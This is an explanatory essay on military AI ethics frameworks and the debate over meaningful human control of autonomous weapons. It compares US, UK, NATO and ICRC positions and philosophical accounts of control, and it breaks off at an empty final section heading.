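# Limits of human control and moral delegation in military AI ethics frameworks

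## What do human-centred frameworks promise, and why are they called incoherent?

Since 2012, governments, alliances and humanitarian organisations have published principles for the use of autonomy and artificial intelligence in war. Most say that armed forces may use such systems only if people keep control, judgement and responsibility over their use. A set of principles built on this condition is a human-centred framework. The US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO each have one, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, argues for a stricter one. Critics argue that nobody can meet the condition, because armies buy this software to work faster than people and find patterns that people miss, and someone who can neither keep up with a machine nor follow its workings does not control it.

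The dispute is mostly about learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that spots tanks in drone footage, engineers give it many thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The engineers can measure how often the finished system is right on test pictures, but they cannot easily tell from its internal numbers why it gives a particular output.

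### Two kinds of system and three places for a person

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition dates from the Pentagon's first policy on the subject, issued in November 2012 and quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. A familiar example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun mounted on warships. In automatic mode, its radar picks out an incoming missile and the gun fires within seconds, while the crew watch. Phalanx entered service around 1980 and follows rules that engineers wrote, so a weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning.

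A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applies machine learning to drone video to find and track possible targets. ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles, is meant to let crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. Its software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, but does not determine whether any of them is hostile. Both programmes appear in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, a 2021 article by Elke Schwarz, one of the frameworks' main critics.

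Requiring a person to take the last step does not settle the argument over human control. At a September 2026 hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that the degree of autonomy is the wrong thing to focus on. He would rather know whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

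The line between the two kinds of system is disputed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that diplomats have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same confusion in the American debate. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone delivers the explosive. Rules written for weapons would then cover programs that only make recommendations.

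A second vocabulary describes the person's position. She is in the loop if each attack needs her approval, as when an officer looks at a vehicle that the software has marked and chooses whether to strike it. She is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while she watches and can stop it, as a Phalanx crew can. She is off the loop if she takes no part after activation. Some anti-radar drones work this way, circling over an area until a radar switches on and then diving at it. Writers apply these labels loosely. Schwarz, for example, puts the human "on the loop" in Project Maven, although a person there triggers every strike. More seriously, the labels describe a person's position but not what she can do from it. "In the loop" covers both an officer who studies each target for ten minutes and one who clicks through forty in a morning.

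The law of armed conflict places two duties on people who use weapons, whatever the machine. Distinction requires them to attack only military targets, so they may strike a lorry carrying shells to a gun battery but not a bus full of commuters. Proportionality forbids them to attack even a military target if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Bringing down an occupied apartment block to silence one machine gun on its roof would break that duty.

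Cameras and classifiers can help with distinction up to a point, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier trying to surrender, and he may look much the same in all three cases. No sensor can measure proportionality, because someone has to weigh expected deaths against an expected gain and decide whether the deaths are too many. Moral delegation means letting a machine settle a question like this, which calls for a moral judgement.

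### What the main texts require

The American text is the oldest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. In the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the directive as unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called it inadequate.

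The rule does not guarantee that somebody will approve each attack, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that did not appear in Pentagon policy. The directive does require anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption, as cyber weapons do. In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, American officials explained that no single level of judgment is appropriate everywhere, and that by judgment they meant decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not include manual control of it. On this reading, a commander could make all of these decisions before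 the weapon finds its target.

Many of the directive's other requirements also apply before the attack. The extract reproduced in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires that a weapon has performed well under realistic conditions, that the people who authorise, direct or operate it act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, and that any AI in it is consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles.

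The Pentagon adopted those principles in February 2020, after its Defense Innovation Board had drafted them the year before. They state that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first and last matter most here. Under "responsible", personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for what they develop and use. Under "governable", engineers build systems so that people can disengage or deactivate one that starts to behave in unintended ways. Being able to switch a system off is much less control than taking part in each decision. Later Pentagon guidance based on the principles has the status of a memo rather than a department instruction, according to Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).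 For weapons, however, the clause in the directive gives the principles themselves firmer standing.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explains that a person may supervise the weapon in real time, or set its operating limits in advance and then let it run. It rejects weapons that would strike without any such involvement, and the policy also calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. British policy thus uses the word "control", which the American directive avoids, although setting limits in advance can count as control.

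NATO's 2021 principles closely follow the American list, including its pairing of judgment and care and its provision for switching a system off. The allies added lawfulness as a separate principle and asked for applications that people can explain as well as trace. Explaining a recommendation is a larger commitment than tracing it. An engineer can trace a recommendation by recording the data and software version behind it. To explain it, she has to give reasons that an officer can understand and a reviewer can check, which may be much harder with a learned system.

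The ICRC's position, set out in a 2019 paper, is the most demanding of the group. It holds that AI must remain a tool that serves human actors and improves their decisions without replacing them. The ICRC has separately proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, but this requirement also covers software that only advises. The position differs in kind from the American rule, because the Pentagon requires only that a person exercise judgment over the use of force at some suitable moment, while the ICRC requires that a person still make the decision.

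Judgment, control, oversight and responsibility are separate demands, and a person can meet some without meeting the others. For example, a commander might send an anti-radar drone over a stretch of desert for two hours. She exercised judgment before launch if she studied the area, knew that nobody lived there and had good reason to think that its only radars belonged to enemy air defences. She has some control because she chose the place and the time limit, but she does not control which radar the drone attacks. A video link would give her oversight, but if it lagged by ten seconds she could watch without being able to intervene. She is responsible throughout, because her superiors or a court can call her to account regardless of what she saw or could do. An operator who has a working stop button but approves every strike without thought has control but exercises no judgment. A general who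 signed a purchase order may be responsible for a strike without having exercised any judgment, control or oversight over it.

The same weapon can satisfy one framework and fail another. The desert drone looks acceptable under the American standard, and probably under the British one if the limits are strict enough. Whether it still counts as a tool of human decision in the ICRC's sense is debatable.

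### The overdue revision of the American directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. Section 3 gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.)

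As of 4 December 2026, there appears to be no public sign of the update. On 16 September, Military Times was still describing the 2023 text as the department's policy. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans for a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons, with a commander to be nominated by 7 January and first operations due by October 2027. It did not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence because that memo dealt with another subject. A revision could also exist without being public, since the summary of the memorandum in Small Wars Journal (2026) includes a classified annex among the items due within the same 90 days. For now, the 2023 text is the latest version that anyone outside government can examine.

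Any account of what the new text would contain is guesswork. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the stated purpose is to keep up with AI's capabilities and to ensure the deliberate adoption of systems that respect the chain of command. The law-firm summary in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* says the update could radically change American policy. It also quotes a requirement that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which sounds like the language of the ethics frameworks. However, the next requirement it lists is for contract terms that prevent any company or adversary from disabling, degrading or materially altering a system the government uses. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sought assurances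 that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. At least part of the control at stake in the memorandum is the government's control over its suppliers, which it could have in full while its operators had very little control over an attack.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a similar promise to the Senate committee's annual defence bill, in a provision to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. A motion to take up the bill failed in July by 50 votes to 46. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) records that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise with the House in mid-November. The bills will lapse if Congress does not finish work on them by 3 January 2027.

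### Schwarz's argument

The case that these commitments do not hang together has its fullest statement in the work of Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London. Schwarz, in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, a short post of 2020 on the law blog Opinio Juris, carries a subtitle that asks whether humanity-centric AI for armed conflict is a contradiction in terms. The article of 2021 supplies most of the detail. She does not number her steps, but the argument comes to this:

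1. Human-centred frameworks allow military AI only if people control it and make the moral judgements themselves.
2. Armed forces value learned systems because these exceed human speed and human comprehension.
3. People cannot control what they cannot follow.
4. A learned system works by classification, and classification settles moral questions before a person sees them.
5. So where learned systems carry real weight in targeting, their use defeats the condition on which the frameworks allow them.

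The first premise fits some frameworks better than others. Schwarz finds a consensus among the parties to the UN talks that a human should retain a "meaningful or appropriate" level of control. She reports that writers on the subject usually want a trained operator who has adequate information about the target, the system and the setting and can intervene in time, and a system that is predictable and well tested. The ICRC would accept most of that. The Pentagon avoided the word "control", so a defender of Directive 3000.09 can say that it never promised control. That answers only half of the premise, because the directive does call for human judgment. If the third and fourth premises are right, they cast doubt on judgment too.

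The second premise is well supported for speed, but less so for comprehension. ATLAS aims for a threefold increase in speed, and Military Times reports that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists fast and precise "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a desired outcome. But no officer wants a system because it is hard to understand. Schwarz quotes the philosopher David Gunkel on things "deliberately designed to exceed our control", and her example is AlphaGo, the Go program whose moves puzzled its own programmers. Those programmers were trying to build a strong player and accepted the opacity as a side effect. The distinction matters because a buyer can try to reduce an unwanted side effect, but would have no reason to buy a product stripped of its main purpose. The premise is safest in a weaker form, that better performance on hard tasks in open surroundings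 tends to come with less understanding. Schwarz also gives this version, which she takes from a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Schwarz divides into cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits. The cognitive limit is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or over one's own evidence. She connects it with an older distinction in psychology between slow, deliberate reasoning and quick, automatic reasoning, in which people play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. The faster and more autonomous the system, the more its operators rely on quick reasoning. The epistemic limit is that an operator rarely knows which data a system learned from or which features of a scene drive its output. If a human commander gave an order that put people with darker skin at greater risk, his subordinate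 might know him well enough to suspect prejudice and object, but she would have no such warning about a skewed data set. The temporal limit is that people have little time to think when a defence finishes its work in seconds. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 that people might learn too late when to turn such a machine off.

Her two examples of machine error are weaker than the point they support. The first is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but the researchers who built it had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. The second, about a network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of tanks from trees, has circulated for decades without a well-documented experiment behind it. Learned systems do pick up on irrelevant features, so her premise still holds, but it doesn't show how often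 the problem arises in equipment that an army has tested.

Schwarz argues that moral control of a machine requires more than the ability to steer it, so an operator must understand its workings in a way that a driver need not understand combustion. Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she holds that a responsible agent must see herself as one, know enough to foresee what may happen, and act from her own process of decision. An operator who triggers a strike on a recommendation she cannot question may fail the second and third conditions, even though she triggers it herself. A critic can accept these conditions and still deny that control requires understanding how a system works, because a commander might reliably foresee what it will do without that understanding. The disagreement then turns on how reliable such foresight can be in war, where an enemy tries to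 create conditions unlike those in which the system was tested.

The fourth premise is separate from the other three and would hold even if machines were slow and transparent. In the 2020 post, Schwarz describes the logic of AI as the "codification of life into computable data" and contrasts this with ethical thinking, which is slow and may never reach a tidy answer. For example, software might rank the households in a town by their likely links to an armed group. Before any officer sees the ranking, someone has chosen what counts as a link, how much a phone call weighs against a shared address and how high a score puts a household on the list. The officer can reject households on the list, but she did not decide what makes a household suspect, and she never considers those that scored just below the cutoff.

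One reply is that humans made those choices. If engineers and intelligence officers set the categories, they made a moral judgement early and out of sight, which is a different complaint from saying that a machine made it. This reply is weaker for learned systems than for a list drawn up by hand, because training sets many of the weights and the people who chose the data may not know what they have decided.

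A disagreement about the word "tool" underlies the premises. The ICRC calls AI a tool, which assumes that it does nothing until someone uses it and then serves whatever purpose that person already has, much as a rifle does. Schwarz rejects that assumption even for simpler technology and thinks it is hopeless for AI. In her view, software that sorts, ranks and hurries changes what its users notice and what they come to regard as reasonable to do. If so, the software gradually erodes the user's independence, even where a framework relies on it.

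Despite these criticisms, Schwarz is sympathetic to the frameworks' purpose. She calls the ICRC's warning important and its aim crucial, and in the 2021 article she defends meaningful human control as a useful legal concept that can secure at least a minimum of human involvement against the drive for autonomy. She allows that training and experience might overcome some of the cognitive limits, although frequent software updates keep disrupting what operators have learned. In the post she accepts that responsible design may one day, in theory, overcome the problem of control, but she is wary of relying on this. She makes no such concession about moral delegation. Morally relevant decisions, she writes, "cannot and should not be delegated to machines", because the person deciding has to feel their moral weight as well as assess the options. Better engineering could therefore change her view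 of control but not her view of delegation, and evidence against one view does not affect the other.

### Three faults that "incoherent" may name

Schwarz describes the problem in several ways, which are different accusations and need different evidence. Her subtitle refers to a contradiction in terms. She also writes of an "irresolvable tension" and claims that nobody can ensure the conditions for moral agency once such weapons are in use. Finally, she relays the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's worry that vague principles make military AI look proper without setting firm limits.

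The most serious fault is self-contradiction. A framework has this fault if no possible state of affairs could satisfy everything in it, however skilled the soldiers and however good the machines. An example would be an order to keep every weapon slow enough for a person to judge each shot, and also to fit every ship with a defence faster than any person. The argument from Schwarz's premises does not quite show a contradiction, because "Use AI only if people control it" is a conditional permission. If people can never control AI, the sentence works as a ban, which may be unwelcome but is consistent. It would produce a contradiction only alongside a second commitment to use the systems regardless. The ICRC has made no such commitment. The Pentagon has come much closer, since its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force, but that conflict is between its ethics and its procurement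 plans, not within the ethics text. A contradiction within a framework is more likely to involve moral delegation, if the framework reserves moral judgement to people but also approves a use that hands such judgement over.

A weaker charge, and one that is easier to support, is that the frameworks' demands are impossible to meet in practice. The demands are consistent, and someone with unlimited time and perfect information could meet them, but real operators with real equipment cannot. Argument alone cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on how people behave in front of a screen and how learned systems behave outside the laboratory. The answer can also vary by use. A framework might be workable for an officer who has two days to examine a bridge but not for a crew with a missile eight seconds away.

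Vagueness is almost the opposite complaint. A framework is too vague to be broken if nobody can describe an attack that would clearly violate it. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is nearly that vague when the department that uses the weapon also decides what is appropriate, although other parts of the directive, such as the senior review, are definite enough for an official to break. Fixing vagueness can cause the other problem. If a ministry replaced "appropriate" with thirty seconds of human examination for every target, violations would be clear, but a ship's crew under missile attack would have to break the rule.

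## What counts as control over a weapon that selects its own targets?

Schwarz's third premise, that people cannot control what they cannot follow, is true only on some meanings of "control". If control means looking at each target and approving each strike, no weapon that selects its own targets is under control, and a framework that requires control forbids all such weapons. If it means choosing carefully beforehand where, when and against what a weapon may act, quite a few of them are under control, perhaps including some that use machine learning. Serious writers defend both readings and several in between.

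A single example will help to compare them. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area and dives at a target, which may be a radar or something else. Suppose that one searches 5 square kilometres for 30 minutes, that it can strike once, and that nobody can steer it or call it back after launch. An officer might send it against enemy warships in the open sea, where it homes in on their radar. Or she might send it over a town, where software trained on labelled pictures searches the camera feed for armed men. If the town has 4,000 residents per square kilometre, 20,000 people live in the search area.

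### Control over individual attacks

The British campaign group Article 36, which works on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013). *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the group with coining the term. A meeting of experts in Berlin had already warned in 2010 of a loss of human control over lethal force.

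The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was a response to possible ambiguity in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, the ministry's own doctrine had discussed letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensor data, without human authorisation. It treated this as only a small technical step, and as "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal tests. Article 36 compared the two statements and warned that British policy might be too ambiguous to mean anything.

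Article 36's main point is that setting a mission's parameters is not enough for human control. Every weapon would pass a test that required only this, because nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters. The group calls for control over each individual attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. An operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, add that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

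Much then depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several target objects, so an officer need not approve every shell in a barrage. On this view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh and timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. But if a state could call a month of strikes across a province "an attack", a single approval would count as control over all of them. The group's 2016 paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, warns that an ever broader concept of attack could dilute human legal judgment until it is meaningless.

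At sea, the officer can meet most of these requirements when she launches. She knows the area, what will make the munition dive (a transmission that matches a warship's radar) and roughly what the warhead does to a ship. A strict reader could still object that nobody has proposed a specific ship to her yet. Over the town, she does not meet the information requirement on any reading, because she does not know which man the munition will hit, what he will be doing or who will be standing next to him.

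Article 36's *Evaluating human control* acknowledges that the phrase is a placeholder, but this gives strict and lenient readers of the sea case no way to settle their disagreement.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define meaningful human control by building on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, from which Schwarz also takes her conditions for responsible agency. On this theory, a person is responsible for an act if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process leading to the act responds to reasons, so that it would have led to a different act if there had been a strong reason against this one. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street but cannot bring himself to go out fails this test, because his phobia stops him from acting on a reason he fully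 accepts. The process must also be the person's own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition and cannot blame the coin for the result, but a victim of brainwashing does not meet it.

This theory does not require the whole process to take place inside a person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and ask whether the commander and the weapon together meet both requirements.

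They call their version of the first requirement tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick, who argued that a true belief is knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Applied to a targeting system and the presence of children, the test has two halves:

- if children were at the target, the system would register them;
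- if no children were there, the system would not register any.

The system's behaviour must change whenever a change in the facts alters what the responsible people have reason to do. A good record is not enough to show this, since the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow could score perfectly on its test pictures and still mistake a husky in a snowfield for a wolf. Probabilistic software can meet this requirement, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose, and the two philosophers leave that question open.

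Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Tracing fails if, for example, the programmers know exactly where the software fails but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept full responsibility but overrate the software. Each condition is met, but by different people, which leaves a responsibility gap. It is doubtful that commanders will meet both conditions just because a procedure requires it. A list based on the work of Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, sets out what a general would have to assess before launch, including the likely presence of civilians, the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance of shutting it down at once and the risk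 that an enemy takes it over.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that current systems would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. But they also hold that people can exercise control from a distance in space and time, so a person need not always decide close to the moment of attack. People can gain control by simplifying the surroundings as well as by improving the machine. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists can remain under control if planners give it a separate lane.

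With no civilians present and an officer who knows the munition's weaknesses, the sea mission could satisfy both tracking and tracing, although a warship that surrendered with its radar still running would expose a failure of tracking. In the town, the software responds to the shape of a weapon, but the relevant reasons concern whether the man is a fighter, a guard or someone surrendering. An officer who understood this perfectly would satisfy tracing, but the munition would still not respond to those reasons.

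The word "relevant" is a weak point in the account. The account discusses a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. It concludes that tracking holds, since the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are. So if the officer wants armed men in the town dead, whoever they are, the same munition that failed the test in the earlier example is under meaningful human control. The account accepts that control does not make a use of force right, and that people may disagree about whose reasons count. But two reviewers could then agree on every technical fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

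### Levels of control and the purposes behind them

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, argue that human control over a weapon is meaningful only if the person in control fills three roles. She is a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon before it kills civilians. She is an "accountability attractor", whom a court can hold responsible if the attack is a crime. She is also a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

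How much involvement this takes varies with the weapon and its use. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels:

1. A person selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
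5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules based on the mission, where it takes place and how the machine works. For example, level 4 is enough for a system that only defends against incoming objects in a well-structured setting, which would cover Phalanx. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming are all reasons for more human involvement. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so strict that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to an operator.

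Two uses of homing missiles show how narrow the pair mean this exception to be. If an officer identifies a particular line of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, the decision is plainly hers, and the pair would place the attack at level 1. The British Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box" for anything that matches its target description. In that mode, they see no link between the officer's decision and what the missile hits. The mode also did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

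The sea mission looks more like the kill box than the line of tanks because it is offensive, the target has a crew and the munition loiters. For crewed targets in a structured setting such as the high seas, Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept no less human control than level 3, so a person would have to approve the dive. The munition as described does not allow this. The officer could argue that half an hour and 5 square kilometres are severe enough limits to qualify for the exception. She might be right, but Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figure for how severe the limits must be. They do say that the Harpy NG, an Israeli anti-radar munition that can search for up to nine hours, raises serious concerns because an enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital in that time. The town mission falls under the default, so a person must select the man as the target.

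The philosopher Jovana Davidovic has distinguished five purposes that human control may serve: safety, responsibility, dignity, the consent of those affected, and public trust in an institution. For public trust, the appearance of control may sometimes be enough. Each purpose can require a person in a different place. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that people can exert control over AI weapons in various ways, and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them.

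Her approach splits the example differently, according to the purpose of control. If the purpose is safety, the empirical question is whether a person on a video link would prevent mistakes. That person might prevent few at sea, where the radar signal identifies a ship better than a blurred picture does, but many in the town. If the purpose is responsibility, the person's place in the process is more flexible. An officer who signs for the launch might be enough for both missions, provided the officer knew enough to have a justified belief about what the munition would hit. If the purpose is dignity, most accounts require a human to be the last link before a death. A warship's crew have as much claim to that as men in a town, even though the empty water around the ship made the sea mission look harmless.

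That is awkward for anyone who, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, wants a controller to perform all of their functions at once. A framework that requires "control" without stating its purpose lets readers choose whichever purpose is easiest to satisfy.

### Wood's defence of weapons outside the loop

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends the very weapons that Amoroso and Tamburrini put at level 5. He calls the demand for direct control over individual attacks a ban in disguise, because it excludes every off-the-loop weapon by definition, along with missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. The Dutch government had earlier taken a position close to his, that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. His argument runs roughly as follows:

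1. Control over a weapon has never required anyone to be present, or able to intervene, when it strikes. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines and fire long-range artillery without losing control of them.
2. People can restrict beforehand what an autonomous weapon is able to do, through its hardware, the place and time of its use, and the description of its targets.
3. Each restriction removes possible outcomes, and those that remain lie closer to what the user intends.
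4. A user who knows the weapon well enough to foresee its effects and restrict them is acting through it, so that the weapon extends her will.
5. A weapon that extends its user's will in this way is under meaningful human control, even while it is beyond anyone's reach.

The restrictions can be crude. A drone with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one without a camera cannot single out people by race. Others take some thought. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites, and might use it over farmland only at night, when farmers have left but enemy tanks remain. Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them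 out, and holds that people need to be in the policy loop.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat. A man sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is coming to visit. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason, but it is still under the man's control, and he is at fault for forgetting. Wood thinks the same is true if the thermostat learns from experience, or if the man can adjust it only in the morning.

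The charge of a disguised ban is only partly fair. Wood worries that each warhead of a weapon that scatters its payload could count as an individual attack, but Article 36 had expressly allowed a single attack to include several target objects. In its 2013 paper, Article 36 also discusses ship-mounted missile defences without condemning them. It notes that their users rely on understanding the sensor and on limiting where and how long it operates, and criticises British doctrine for giving no guidance on setting such limits. By Wood's own account, Heather Roff, co-author of the 2016 briefing, has since denied that meaningful human control was ever about direct physical control. Both sides accept that limits matter but disagree about how tight they must be before a launch counts as a decision about a particular attack.

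At sea, Wood's third step works well. Suppose a patrol aircraft confirms at launch that no civilian vessel is within 30 kilometres of the box. A ship doing 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so no civilian ship at or below that speed can reach the box before the munition expires. The officer can rule out hitting these ships from time and distance alone, without relying on the munition's ability to recognise anything. No similar calculation is possible in the town, because the civilians are inside the box from the start.

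The officer in the town has to rely on the target description, which creates a problem for the argument. A limit written in advance has no effect until the weapon applies it. A timer needs no interpretation, and a boundary needs only a correct position, though jamming can interfere with that. A radar signature requires the munition to compare a signal with a stored pattern. "Armed man" requires it to classify a picture, and if the software is a learned system, nobody wrote down what the phrase means. The officer intends to limit the attack to armed men, but she has actually limited it to whatever the software learned to classify that way from labelled pictures, which might include a plumber carrying a length of pipe.

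Wood recommends requiring several sensors to agree, setting confidence thresholds and listing protected markings. These safeguards should reduce errors, but the software also has to apply them, and a list of markings helps only if the software recognises them. A better reply is that soldiers also interpret their orders, and nobody says that a commander loses control of a platoon because "engage armed men" leaves it some judgement. But a soldier can notice when the order did not foresee a case and hold fire or ask, which the munition cannot do.

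He would also say that a known risk of error is compatible with control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing cannot foresee where each fragment will go and may kill a civilian inside, yet he controls the grenade. But fragments scatter around the spot where the grenade lands, so the thrower can reduce the danger to bystanders by choosing the spot. The danger from a classification error is harder to limit in this way, because the error steers the munition towards the wrong person, wherever he is in the 5 square kilometres.

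Wood limits his claim to users who act in good faith and know their weapons, and to systems that do not keep learning in the field. He adds that he is not making a positive case for using off-the-loop weapons. He also does not think that keeping a person in the loop guarantees control. Decision-support systems can tempt people to hand over their will to a machine, which he regards as potentially the greater hazard.

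### Where the verdicts part

None of these accounts gives the officer a good defence for the town mission, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Article 36 would say she lacks meaningful control, as would Amoroso and Tamburrini. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree, as long as the reasons that count are legal ones. On Wood's account, whether she has control depends on what she believes about the software. If she thinks it can tell fighters from other armed men, she lacks the competence that control requires. If she knows it cannot and launches anyway, she may be fully in control and in breach of the duty of distinction. Wood similarly holds that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses it with gross negligence.

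How much protection a framework's promise of meaningful human control offers depends on what the term means. Under the less demanding meaning, an army could keep every autonomous weapon under meaningful human control and still kill the wrong people, and any protection for the town would have to come from the law on distinction and precautions. The more demanding meanings include some of that protection in the definition of control, but they also forbid more weapons.

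The accounts differ more sharply on the sea mission because they disagree about whether the officer may launch at all. Wood would allow the launch, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven probably would too, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want someone to approve the dive. Much of this disagreement disappears if the search lasts nine hours, like the Harpy NG's. A ship travelling at 30 knots could then arrive from 500 kilometres away, so no patrol could guarantee that the sea would stay empty. Wood himself says that precautions must increase with the time between launch and impact, and at some point the officer would have no further precautions to take.

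With the shorter search, the sea mission is a fair counterexample to Schwarz's third premise as a general claim. The officer can foresee what the munition may hit without following it in flight or understanding its electronics. She can do so because of the time limit, the boundary, the empty water and a radar signal that engineers can describe by rule. The munition may not need machine learning, whereas Schwarz's conclusion concerns learned systems that play a substantial part in targeting. In the town, targeting depends almost entirely on the classifier, because the limits on place and time still leave 20,000 people inside the box. The officer's control is therefore limited by how well she knows what the classifier will do when it encounters them.

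## How far can people predict and bound a learned system?

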